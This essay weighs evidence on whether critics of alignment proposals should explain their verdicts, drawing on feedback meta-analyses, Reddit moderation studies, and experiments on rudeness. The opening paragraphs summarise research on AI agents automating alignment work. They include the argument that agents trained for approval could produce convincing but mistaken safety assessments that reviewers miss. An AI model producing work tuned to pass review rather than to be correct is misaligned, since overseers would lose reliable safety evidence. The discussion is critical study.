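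In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported that Claude agents had reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour they were given to fix in small models, including deception and flattery. The fixes also worked on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven kinds for which human researchers had proposed fixes, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 humans had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic also describes a test in which a weaker Claude model closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of a stronger one within 60 hours. The version Anthropic released, after its usual alignment training, had closed 72%.

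None of this proves that the approach will work on systems much more capable than people. Laboratories have commercial reasons to automate research anyway, and they could all be making the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear having AI systems design their successors, though others hope this will produce a breakthrough in alignment. OpenAI concedes that it can't assume progress in alignment will keep pace with its systems' abilities. But a newcomer who abandoned the topic in 2022 because someone called it a bad idea would have left what became one of the field's main lines of work.

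Knowing johnswentworth's reason would have helped a newcomer more than the verdict alone. That reason implies that automated research should go best where people can tell whether an answer is right, and be dangerous where they can't. The results so far fit this, since both of Anthropic's studies used problems with a numerical score. They don't settle the dispute, because johnswentworth's worry is about problems without a score. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on those problems and made little progress. He still thinks researchers can find measures for many parts of alignment.

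Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, develop a similar objection in more detail. They call the use of AI agents for alignment research a leading proposal, and argue that it could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. The agents also share the same training and so may share blind spots, which would make ten studies that agree much weaker evidence than they seem. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research the first sign of one could be the release of a dangerous system.

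Bowkis and colleagues say where they expect the failure, so other researchers can plan around it. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as one reason for choosing problems in which a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Someone who had heard only "bad idea" would not have known to make that distinction.

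## Whether being given reasons helps people learn

Learning why one idea fails helps a newcomer with the next only if they recognise the same flaw in a different form. Education researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how much people learn from feedback, and other researchers have followed millions of Reddit users after a moderator rejected something they posted. None of this work concerns alignment proposals, so its value here depends on how similar the situations are.

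### How often feedback makes things worse

To combine experiments that used different tests, researchers convert each result to an effect size. The usual one, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average with feedback − average without feedback) / standard deviation

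Suppose students without feedback average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and students with feedback average 65. Then d is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the students with feedback score above the average student without it, compared with 50% if feedback made no difference.

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from studies that told people something about how well they had done a task. Feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of 0.41, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Chance differences between samples couldn't explain the drops, and neither could whether the feedback was positive or negative. In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi wrote that they had found no evidence that hearing about failure and hearing about success had different effects on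 average.

This should reassure critics who worry that bad news is itself harmful. But people did worse with feedback than without it in more than a third of these comparisons, which weakens the argument that a verdict without reasons is better than silence.

### Marks and explanations

A cross beside a wrong answer is the closest classroom equivalent to a verdict without reasons. Van der Kleij and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes*, combined 70 effect sizes from 40 studies in which a computer responded to students' answers. They distinguished three kinds of feedback: marking answers right or wrong, giving the correct answer, and elaborated feedback, which includes an explanation or a hint. The last two columns of the table convert their averages into points on the test above and into the share of students who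 would score above the comparison group's average.

| What the computer gave | Effect size | Gain in points | Share above the comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 0.5 | 52% |
| The correct answer | 0.32 | 3.2 | 63% |
| An explanation or hint | 0.49 | 4.9 | 69% |

Marking answers without explaining them did almost nothing to help people learn. Explanations especially helped with higher-order learning, such as applying an idea to a new problem instead of recalling it. A newcomer needs this kind of learning to notice that a second proposal has the same flaw as the first.

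According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site that interviewed van der Kleij, marking failed because students who had to try again tended to click on other answers without thinking until they found the right one. In some experiments they did worse than students who got no feedback. A newcomer who hears "This won't work" and sends in one variation after another is doing something similar, though each attempt may take a week.

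Newcomers probably think harder between attempts than students who can just click again. But marking an answer wrong on a four-option question rules out a quarter of the possible answers, while rejecting an alignment proposal rules out one idea among a practically unlimited number. If students learn little from being told only that a multiple-choice answer is wrong, there is little reason to expect newcomers to learn more from a bare verdict, unless it prompts them to look for the flaw themselves.

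The explanations varied a lot. Some worked through an entire maths problem and others only asked whether the student had solved anything similar before, according to The Hechinger Report. In one of the most successful experiments, Alfred Valdez taught basic statistics to university students and told them beforehand that they had to get 90% of the questions right. A student who didn't know whether an unusually large number affects the mean or the median more would get a reminder of both definitions and could try again. Valdez said that learners don't usually like hints, because hints make them work, so they need an incentive to use them. In another experiment he had seen, students who could choose their feedback chose the explanations that required the least thought.

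A larger analysis by Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, ranked types of feedback using 163 effect sizes from 77 experiments. Elaborated feedback was most likely to be the best, both for recall and for applying knowledge to new problems, and simple marking was less effective than the other types. Mertens and colleagues found more benefit in "try again" feedback than van der Kleij did: letting students answer until they were correct worked better than marking alone. But those students always reach a correct answer eventually, while someone who keeps proposing ways to align an AI may never reach one.

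Individual experiments are less consistent. Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, randomly assigned students to receive either explanations or right-or-wrong marks and found no significant difference in how much they learned. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Elaborated feedback and learning*, compared a detailed explanation with a brief cue among 107 students. The explanation helped students apply what they had learned to new problems when the exercise required them to produce their own answers, as proposal writers must.

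Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, reviewed 435 studies of feedback in education more broadly, with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.48 after they dropped 35 extreme results. Rewards and punishments, which tell the learner very little, averaged 0.24. Corrective feedback, which includes both right-or-wrong marks and correct answers, averaged 0.46, and what they call high-information feedback averaged 0.99. They conclude that feedback works better when it contains more information.

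The 0.99 would be a generous estimate of what a critic achieves by writing "Fails: the reporter can answer at random", because high-information feedback not only corrects the work but also helps learners manage their attention, emotions or motivation. Only 42 of the results are for feedback of this kind, and the studies that used it may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The averages are probably too high in general, since journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), and studies that only tested people before and after reported larger effects than studies with a control group (0.63 against 0.42).

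Wisniewski and colleagues found that about a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and that 86% of the feedback behind those effects consisted of rewards or punishments. As a possible explanation, they suggest that feedback can undermine people's sense of autonomy and competence when it is "controlling, negative and uninformative". A bare verdict against a proposal is both negative and uninformative, and a silent downvote is arguably a small punishment.

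### Reddit users whose posts disappear

The places where newcomers post their ideas are more like Reddit than a classroom. Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities and remove about a fifth of all posts, often without saying why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. 37% didn't understand why their post had been removed, and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to think the removal was fair and to expect to post again.

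People can find a decision fair and still repeat the mistake. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to find out whether explanations change what users do. Users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a person writing the explanation.

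Moderators choose who gets an explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether explanations reduce repeat offences. Suppose they remove 1,000 posts, half from sincere newcomers and half from spammers, and that 20% of the newcomers and 60% of the spammers will break the rules again. If moderators explain the removal to 80% of the newcomers and 20% of the spammers, then 28% of the people who got an explanation will reoffend, against 52% of those who didn't. Explanations would seem to cut repeat offences nearly in half even if they had no effect. Regression models like the ones Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert used can adjust for differences recorded in the data, but sincerity is hard to measure.

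People also disagree about what counts as a reason. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a discussion of the study among people who build and run forums, one participant wanted moderators to pick an explanation from a menu, so that authors would know what to fix. Another replied that authors already see the type of complaint, such as "off topic" or "inappropriate". Someone then imagined an author's reaction to "inappropriate": "Whaddya mean, inappropriate?! This post is totally fine!" A label helps only if it narrows down what to change, which "off topic" does fairly well and "inappropriate" barely does.

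*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 Reddit users. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes. The improvement was larger when they received an explanation or guidelines, but the result suggests that people also learn from the removal itself and from seeing other people's posts disappear. Some of the improvement may not come from learning, because a person's next post will often be better than one a moderator picked out as bad.

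*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million cases in which Reddit moderators left the user a message. In routine cases, users who got a more elaborate explanation were less likely to keep breaking the rules. For serious violations, such as harmful or illegal content, elaborate explanations could backfire. The routine cases are the relevant ones here, because a newcomer's flawed proposal isn't misconduct. The pattern is only suggestive, because Zhou and colleagues tested 480 interactions between wording and circumstances, and only 33 remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

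### Experiments on rejected and unfinished posts

Random assignment removes the problem of moderators choosing whom to explain things to. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, ran an experiment with 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities. Some users, chosen at random, saw messages about a community's rules while drafting a post. In r/AskReddit, for example, titles must end with a question mark, and someone who left it out would see a message and couldn't post until they added it.

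Users who got this guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up three days later. Their posts also got 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes. Newcomers benefited about as much as experienced users. The guidance didn't make anyone more active in the community in other ways, so there is no sign that it made people more eager to take part.

This is good evidence that people can use a specific reason when they get it in time. But the tool could also block a bad post, which a critic can't do. It also stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have remembered the rules without it. The equivalent for alignment would be a list of common counterexamples that a newcomer checks before posting. Someone with a plan to reward varied answers would then read, before working on the plan for a month, that a reporter can get the reward by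 answering at random.

Other studies looked at whether people change their behaviour when they don't know that anyone has objected. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) summarises an earlier study of Facebook, which compared comments that the site quietly hid with comments that it removed while notifying the commenter. Commenters who were notified became less likely to write similar comments, but quiet hiding had no significant effect. This gives some support to defenders of short verdicts, because a newcomer who hears "This won't work" at least knows that someone objects. The comparison doesn't show what giving a reason would have added.

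Grüning and Katsaros's own trials, on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, tested whether readers change when they see fewer offensive posts or comments. They are less relevant here because they did not test whether authors learn from having a post rejected. In each trial, the site hid offensive posts or comments from half of 100,000 users. In the second, views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but users wrote no fewer offensive posts themselves.

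Very short feedback can work when people already know the standard. In a large randomised trial on Twitter that Grüning and Katsaros also describe, a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made people less likely to send it and less likely to write offensive tweets later. Most adults can see what is offensive about their own tweet once they are prompted to reread it. An experienced alignment researcher might be helped in the same way by "Look at your reward again", but a newcomer who has never thought about dishonest reporters probably wouldn't know what to look for.

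### Struggling before being told

Some teachers hold back explanations on purpose. In productive failure, a method associated with the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students first attempt a complex problem that depends on ideas nobody has taught them. They usually fail, but come up with several ways to represent the problem and try to solve it. A teacher then builds on these attempts to explain the right approach. Researchers compare this sequence with the ordinary one, in which the explanation comes before the problems.

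Tanmay Sinha, who reviewed these comparisons with Kapur in 2021, explained the results to Tech & Learning in *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*. If students only need to compute a standard deviation, explaining first works just as well. If they need to understand why the steps work, or to use the idea in a different problem, letting them struggle first seems much better. Struggling first had no such advantage for second and fifth graders.

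*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), an article from ETH Zurich, describes a course at the university in which students could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester. Roughly 60% did, and their pass rate was about 66%, which is 20% higher than the course's past average of 55%. The article presents this as clear evidence for the method, but the students chose whether to take part. If the 60% who did the exercises were keener students who would have passed at a rate of 66% without them, and the others passed at a rate of 38.5%, the overall rate would still be the usual 55%.

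Even the controlled comparisons of productive failure with ordinary teaching don't support withholding reasons altogether. Both groups get the explanation, so the experiments test when to give it. Researchers who study productive failure include a teaching phase partly because students may not discover the right idea on their own. When the method does no better than ordinary teaching, an important cause seems to be that the lessons didn't follow its design closely. A critic who writes "This won't work" and leaves tells the learner that the proposal fails but omits the explanation that both groups received.

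Research on productive failure supports letting a trainee look for the flaw first, as long as the mentor explains it afterwards. It may also support explaining at once, because someone who submits a proposal has often been struggling with the problem for weeks already. The proposal is then the initial attempt, and the critic's counterexample can be the instruction that follows. A mentor could reply that the trainee has practised building proposals but not finding flaws in them. That would justify waiting another evening or week before explaining, but hardly never explaining at all.

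Research doesn't establish precisely when to give feedback. *Supporting learning from text*, a meta-analysis of 104 comparisons involving 6,124 readers, found that feedback worked better right after people read a text than while they were reading it. The Hechinger Report said that a short delay is better for complicated material. Van der Kleij and colleagues saw such a pattern in their 2015 data, but it wasn't statistically significant.

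### Where there is no answer key

In nearly all these studies, the right answer was known. When the computer marked an answer to a statistics question wrong, it was correct, and its explanation presumably was too. Reddit's moderators write their own communities' rules, so they can hardly be wrong that a title needs a question mark. An alignment critic, however, can be wrong about whether an idea fails and about why.

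This makes reasons riskier than they are in a classroom. In van der Kleij and colleagues' 2015 analysis, explanations beat simple marking by 0.44. Suppose that a wrong explanation does as much harm as a right one does good, and that learners believe whatever they hear. If a share q of explanations is wrong, the advantage becomes

0.44 × (1 − 2q)

The hypothetical critic who rejected 905 ideas, 50 of them sound, would be wrong at least 5.5% of the time, which reduces the advantage to at most 0.39. The advantage falls to 0.22 if a critic is wrong a quarter of the time, and to zero if a critic is wrong half the time. But learners can check a reason before they believe it, and classroom experiments with reliable answer keys can't measure the benefit of doing so.

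An alignment critic also can't supply the correct answer, because nobody has one. In the classroom studies, giving the correct answer accounted for much of the improvement over simple marking, and many of the explanations included that answer. A newcomer who reads "Fails: the reporter can answer at random" learns why one reward doesn't work, but not which reward would. The benefit could well be smaller than 0.44 for this reason, even if the critic is always right.

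Newcomers also differ from the students in these experiments, most of whom were working through exercises that someone else had set. A newcomer who has spent months on their own idea has much more reason to study an objection carefully, and perhaps more reason to resist it. They may also have peers to ask. In Wisniewski and colleagues' analysis, feedback between students had an average effect of 0.85, against 0.47 for feedback from teachers. This fits johnswentworth's preference for having newcomers criticise one another, but the support is weak because the 0.85 figure comes from only eight studies.

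Reasons probably help newcomers to alignment more than bare verdicts do, because the advantage is largest where people have to apply an idea to a new problem. How much they help is unknown. A training programme such as MATS could find out by having mentors write a verdict and a reason for every proposal they reject. Some participants, chosen at random, would see the reason at once, others after a week of looking for the flaw, and the rest only when the study was over. Judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would then count how many of the participants' next proposals had the same flaw, and rate the quality of those proposals. If the true difference in ratings between two groups were 0.44 standard deviations, the study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 in each group, the chance would be about 40%.

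## Whether a harsh tone does harm of its own

Someone who has just been insulted may learn nothing from a good reason. Alex Turner's and Thomas Kwa's accounts of talking to Nate Soares suggest that this happens, but they can't show how much of the harm came from his manner. An experiment can show how much harm a harsh tone does if it gives one group harsh criticism and another gentle criticism, with the same amount of explanation. Otherwise, if the harshly criticized group does worse, the cause could be either the insult or the missing information.

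### Criticism that was both harsh and vague

Research on harsh criticism at work goes back largely to three studies that the psychologist Robert Baron published in 1988. In the first, 83 undergraduates received either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. Those who received destructive criticism became angrier and more tense, and said they would be more likely to resist or avoid the critic in a future disagreement and less likely to collaborate or compromise. In the second study, of 106 undergraduates, those who received destructive criticism of one task set lower goals on two further tasks, and had less confidence in their ability, than those who received constructive criticism or no feedback. In the third, 108 employees of a food-processing company rated poor use of criticism as a more important cause of conflict than competition over resources.

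Baron's constructive criticism was specific and considerate, and it didn't blame poor work on the person's own failings. His destructive criticism was vague and inconsiderate, and it did blame the person. Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues (2015), in *Subtly offending feedback*, quote an example from the first study, in which students had planned a campaign for a new product: "I wasn't impressed at all. The whole thing needs to be fixed." The critic then suggested that the student hadn't tried, or perhaps lacked talent. This criticism insults the student without identifying what to fix. Baron therefore compared harsh criticism without reasons to gentle criticism with reasons, so the difference in their effects could be due to either the tone or the reasons.

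The group that got no feedback is a more useful comparison, because those students received no explanation either. They still set higher goals than the students who got destructive criticism, so an insulting verdict did more damage than silence. This weakens the defense that a harsh verdict is better than no reply, but it doesn't apply to "This won't work", which contains no insult. Lower goals may also be a sensible response to hearing that you did badly.

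Krings and colleagues also describe two later experiments meant to test harsh wording and the critic's explanation for a failure separately. Hareli and Hess (2008) left out harsh expressions and varied only the explanation. Participants expected to be hurt most when the critic blamed the failure on something permanent about them. Raver and colleagues (2012) used harsh words without stating a cause. Their participants imagined giving a presentation, hearing that the analysis was "incomplete and careless", and then overhearing the critic call it useless. This made them angry and lowered their trust in the critic. But the constructive version seems to have included advice on how to improve, while the harsh one contained little more than the statement that the analysis needed improving. So the harsh group probably got less explanation here too.

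In their own experiment, Krings and colleagues had 132 Swiss students listen to a professor commenting on another student's paper, always in a friendly voice. The students rated each comment on twelve adjectives, with 5 as the best score. Comments that stated a problem and gave advice averaged 3.99 and 3.58. Comments that directly attacked the student's competence, for example by saying the student "did not understand at all" how to organise a paper, averaged 2.37.

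Some comments fell in between. In one, the professor said that the paper's structure was a problem the student could easily have solved by changing the order of the chapters. This names both the fault and the remedy, yet comments of this type averaged only 2.94. Apparently people notice contempt even when it comes with a reason and a pleasant voice. A similar comment from an alignment critic would be "The reporter can answer at random, which you could have spotted in a minute."

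However, these students were judging feedback on somebody else's paper, and nobody tested whether the feedback helped anyone write a better one. The researchers also averaged the ratings for all the adjectives, which included "informative", "instructive" and "condescending", so a low score could mean that a comment was insulting, unhelpful or both.

### Plain comments on computer code

Code review, in which programmers check one another's work before it goes into a shared project, is closer to alignment critique. The reviewer looks for flaws and reports them in writing, often to someone less experienced. In *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues (2022) asked 93 people who work on software to imagine receiving two reviews, one destructive and one constructive. The comments came from real projects and included "This is seriously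 obtuse" (destructive) and "You don't need to protect instanceOf against null pointers" (constructive).

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated constructive reviews 1.34 for helping them improve the code and destructive ones −0.47. Their motivation to keep working on the task was 1.11 after constructive reviews and −0.13 after destructive ones. Their willingness to work with the same reviewer again was 1.14 and −1.16, respectively. Women were significantly less willing than men to work with the reviewer after a destructive comment. As in Baron's studies, the destructive comments were both rude and vague, so the comparison can't separate the effects of rudeness from those of vagueness.

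The constructive example is blunt. It has no thanks, praise or hedging, and just tells the programmer what is unnecessary, much as "Fails: the reporter can answer at random" does. Respondents gave the constructive reviews an average of 1.35 for appropriateness. Some added that blunt comments were fine if they were useful, but became a problem when they were insulting. One preferred direct wording because it was "easier to parse and act upon". These results don't suggest that a critic who gives a reason also needs to soften it.

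Gunawardena and colleagues asked separately how common vague and inconsiderate negative comments were. Of the 87 respondents who received reviews, 55% got vague comments, such as "This is a hack", at least once a year. Only 22% got inconsiderate ones, such as "You have to be stupid to do this". Among the 86 who gave reviews, 23 admitted to vague comments and one to inconsiderate ones. Perhaps a few people write most of the inconsiderate comments, or people don't notice their own.

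The survey is also a rough test of whether harshness stops people from asking for reasons. When invited to reply to each review, 41 of the 93 respondents asked for more information after the destructive one. Only nine did so after the constructive one, presumably because it already told them what they needed. If respondents would really do what they wrote, at least 44% of them would ask after a comment that was both rude and vague. But the reviewer was imaginary, so asking took no courage, and one respondent wrote that inconsiderate feedback creates a place where people "are not confident enough to ask for help".

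More recent work still combines the two faults. In *When Feedback Crosses the Line*, Zhao, Dunkailo and colleagues (2026) report that destructive criticism often leads to lasting emotional damage and worse performance, based on research on 402 American employees. They count "judgment without guidance" as destructive criticism, along with character attacks and public shaming.

### Rudeness without any criticism of the work

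Another way to separate tone from explanation is to leave out feedback. *Does Rudeness Really Matter?* (Porath and Erez, 2007) reports three experiments that exposed students to rudeness unrelated to their performance. The students then had ten minutes to solve ten anagrams and five minutes to think of uses for a brick.

In the first experiment, the experimenter turned away a latecomer and then either said nothing or complained that students at that university were always late and unprofessional. In the second, students went to the wrong room because they had missed a sign on the door. A professor there either directed them to the right room or asked "Can't you read?" and scolded them for disturbing her. In the third, students only imagined the rude or neutral version of one of these scenes and wrote a story about it.

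| Source of the rudeness | Anagrams solved: neutral group | Anagrams solved: rudeness group | Brick uses: neutral group | Brick uses: rudeness group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | 5.04 | 3.78 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| A professor in another room | 5.18 | 3.21 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| An imagined scene | 5.96 | 4.47 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

The differences in anagram performance amount to effect sizes of about 0.60, 0.96 and 0.69. Judges who didn't know which group a student was in also rated the brick uses as less creative after rudeness. Rudeness also made students much less helpful. When the experimenter in the second study dropped books, 73% of the neutral group helped pick them up, against 24% of the group the professor had scolded, although the experimenter had done nothing to them.

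Porath and Erez think the students were distracted because they kept going over what had happened. In the third experiment, students memorised fifteen pairs of words before imagining the scene. Afterwards the neutral group recalled 13.1 pairs and the rudeness group 11.0. Once Porath and Erez adjusted for recall, rudeness no longer had a significant effect on the other tasks. This fits their explanation, but poor recall could also be another effect of the rudeness rather than the cause of the others. Bad moods don't seem to have been responsible, since rudeness didn't worsen the students' reported mood in the second or third experiment.

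Neither group received any explanation, so missing information can't account for these results. If an insult uses up attention in this way, a newcomer who receives one with a counterexample may have trouble following the counterexample. But the experiments measured how people worked within about an hour of the rudeness, and Porath and Erez say they don't know how long the effects last. A newcomer who rereads the criticism the next morning may no longer be affected.

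The rudeness in Porath and Erez's study was also plainly contemptuous. A blunt professor would have said, "Wrong room. Read the sign on the door." They didn't test whether a remark like that would have made participants do worse on the anagrams.

### Rudeness in hospitals

Professionals doing their ordinary work might be harder to distract than students. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues tested 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units in Israel, each with a doctor and two nurses. The teams treated a mannequin that represented a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease, while a foreign expert supposedly watched by webcam.

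Before the exercise, about half the teams heard the expert say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes in, he added that medical staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department, and that he hoped he wouldn't get sick during his visit. The other teams heard neutral remarks. Judges who didn't know which remarks a team had heard then watched recordings and scored each person from 1 to 5. Average scores for diagnosis were 2.65 after the rude remarks and 3.18 after the neutral ones, and average scores for procedures such as resuscitation were 2.77 and 3.26.

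The rude remarks also made people share less information and seem less comfortable asking teammates for help. Sharing less information was associated with worse diagnosis, and asking for less help was associated with procedures being done worse. This is some of the best evidence that rudeness discourages people from asking questions, though here they were asking teammates, not the person who had been rude.

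The researchers kept the team's own performance out of the expert's script, so again neither group got an explanation of anything it had done wrong. But the groups differed in more than tone. Eric Widera pointed out on GeriPal, a medical blog, that the expert's remarks were judgmental and disparaging as well as rude, and that being judged might itself have harmed performance, especially in an exercise where people were already being evaluated. The neutral teams heard no negative judgement. To isolate tone, the researchers would have needed a third group that heard the same low opinion of Israeli medicine in polite words.

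The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of the trial, *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance*, praised the blinding and the standardised recordings. It also noted that the researchers didn't say whether anyone had validated the scoring, and that it is unclear how much a half-point difference would matter to a patient.

Several of the same researchers have since found similar effects. *Rudeness and Team Performance*, by Gale, Erez and colleagues, reports five studies in which rudeness harmed how teams worked. *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017) reports a further trial with 39 neonatal teams, in which the baby's mother spoke the rude lines, again without referring to how well the team was doing.

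Tests by other groups would be more reassuring, and at least two exist. *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, a review of incivility in healthcare, describes an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists had to notice that a simulated patient was bleeding internally. When the surgeon was polite, 91% of trainees passed, compared with 64% when the surgeon was rude to the nurses. The surgeon wasn't criticising the trainees, so this too is evidence about rudeness rather than harsh feedback.

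The other result is more mixed. According to *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, a systematic review, Johnson and colleagues (2020) had an actor treat some teams of nurses rudely just before a simulated cardiac arrest. Overall scores for resuscitation and teamwork did not differ significantly, but 66% of the teams that had met the rude actor made the serious mistake of giving two shocks, and none of the other teams did. The 58 nurses worked in teams of two to four, so there were at most 29 teams. A gap this wide is still hard to dismiss, unless the researchers checked for many kinds of mistake and this one stood out.

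Hostility can also make people try harder. In six studies of trash-talking, which means boasting to opponents or insulting them, Yip et al. (2018) found that it increased people's effort in competitions. Some newcomers may likewise work harder to prove a hostile critic wrong. But trash-talking also made its targets more likely to cheat and worse at a creative task, and incivility reduced effort among people who were supposed to cooperate. Both of these last two effects, on creativity and on cooperation, may apply to alignment, since inventing a proposal is creative work and the critic is supposed to be on the same side.

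### Unprofessional and unsupported reviews

Peer review is probably the closest established practice to criticising research proposals. Silbiger and Stubler surveyed scientists in 2019 about unprofessional reviews. Different groups reported receiving them about equally often, but people from groups underrepresented in science were more likely to say the reviews had damaged their confidence, productivity or careers. This is a reason not to judge the harm of contempt by its effect on the most secure recipients. But Silbiger and Stubler counted comments as unprofessional if they lacked constructive criticism, as well as if they were cruel, so the survey can't separate the effect of a harsh tone from the effect of missing explanation. It also relied on people's own accounts of what had affected them.

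Gerwing and colleagues (2020) counted demeaning or otherwise unprofessional remarks in reviewers' reports separately from criticism that was incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported. The second fault was much more common, which agrees with the code reviewers' reports of far more vague comments than inconsiderate ones. If alignment critics are similar, more newcomers suffer from poorly reasoned criticism than from contempt. But a rarer fault can still do more harm each time it occurs, and Gerwing and colleagues measured how often the faults occurred, not how they affected authors.

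### The same criticism with a different note

Two sets of experiments kept the criticism the same and changed what came with it. Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) gave Black and white university students critical feedback on their essays. Some students received only the criticism. Others also learned that the reviewer was applying high standards and believed they could meet them. Among students who received only the criticism, Black students were more likely than white students to think the reviewer was biased, and were less motivated to revise. The added message largely closed these gaps.

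Yeager and colleagues (2014) tried something similar in schools. Teachers commented on pupils' essays as usual, and the researchers attached one of two notes. One said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the pupil could meet them, while the other said only that the comments were feedback. The first note made pupils more likely to revise their essays, and the benefit was clearest among Black pupils. The researchers assigned the notes at random after the teachers had written their comments, so both groups received the same amount of explanation on average.

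These experiments are the best evidence here that people can make more use of the same reasons when the critic also says how they see the recipient. They didn't test contempt, since the comparison group got ordinary criticism, and they didn't test softening, since the critics didn't hide or play down any faults. A blunt critic could apply this by writing "This fails because the reporter can answer at random. I hold proposals to a high standard, and I think you can find a better one." The second sentence would have to be true, and a critic who has read only one proposal may not know whether it is.

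Trust may explain the result. A pupil who suspects that a teacher thinks little of them can read criticism as confirmation, and the note removes that suspicion. Jacob Falkovich's change of heart about Said Achmiz was similar, since Achmiz's comments stayed the same and only Falkovich's idea of what lay behind them changed. An alignment newcomer who has never met the critic has little basis for judging what the critic thinks of them. If trust is the explanation, the note should matter most for strangers and least for colleagues who already respect each other, but these studies of students can't confirm that for researchers.

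### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied tone and explanation independently in feedback on research proposals. An experiment that did would need six groups, to test gentle, blunt and harsh wording each with and without an explanation.

Each participant would submit a proposal, and an expert would write down its main flaw before knowing which group the participant was in. A second person would then rewrite the verdict in the assigned tone. The stated flaw would have to be identical in all three tones. The harsh version might read "Fails: the reporter can answer at random, as anyone competent would have seen", and the blunt version would omit the last six words. Participants could reply, and anyone who asked what was wrong would get the expert's objection in the same tone as before.

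The researchers would record who asked and who submitted a second proposal. Judges would assess the second proposals as in the suggested MATS trial. The results would have to include people who gave up. Otherwise, harsh criticism would look like good teaching if it drove away everyone but the most capable.

The pattern of results would show how harshness does harm, if it does. If the harm comes only from missing reasons, tone should make no difference to participants who are given a reason. If harshness mainly stops people from asking why, it should do most of its harm where the critic gave no reason. If it distracts people, as Porath and Erez believe, it should do harm whether or not the critic gave a reason. If gentle and blunt reasons work equally well but harsh ones don't, critics could concentrate on leaving out insults rather than softening their critiques.

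Detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between harsh and blunt wording would again take about 80 people for each tone, or 240 in all. Testing whether harshness does more harm without a reason than with one would take many more, because it means comparing two uncertain differences. If the true gap between those differences were also 0.44, each group would need about 160 people, which is roughly 970 for all six groups, or 650 without the gentle ones.

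Training programmes for alignment researchers would struggle to supply so many people. The experiment could use university students instead, after an hour's lesson on the diamond and the reporter. Reviewers could draw on the counterexamples that the contest judges have already published. But a student who has spent an hour on an idea has less to lose than a newcomer who has spent months on one, so the experiment might underestimate how much a harsh tone hurts.

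The experiment would also have to insult people on purpose. The researchers could warn participants that some reviews would be rude and explain everything afterwards, but a warning might make the rudeness hurt much less. One solution is to have everyone agree in general terms to receive criticism that may upset them, then warn only half the participants in each harsh group about the tone. This would also test whether warnings work.

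## Whether critics can afford to give reasons

Critics who accept that reasons help newcomers can still say they have no time to write them. This is the strongest excuse for a bare verdict when proposals arrive in bulk. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that in 2025 the moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60. Explaining 30 rejections a day would take fifteen hours at half an hour each, but only half an hour at one minute each. The excuse therefore depends on how much a critic can explain in about a minute.

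### One explanation for many proposals

The Alignment Research Center faced a similar problem in early 2022, when its contest on eliciting latent knowledge received 197 proposals. It awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The other 141 proposals (72%) received no award.

Most entries explored approaches the judges had already considered, and the judges hadn't expected so many people to have the same ideas. Because the entries were so similar, the judges could answer about 90% of them in a single post, which sorts the entries into families and explains what goes wrong with each family. The post covers nine strategies at length and seven more in a paragraph or two.

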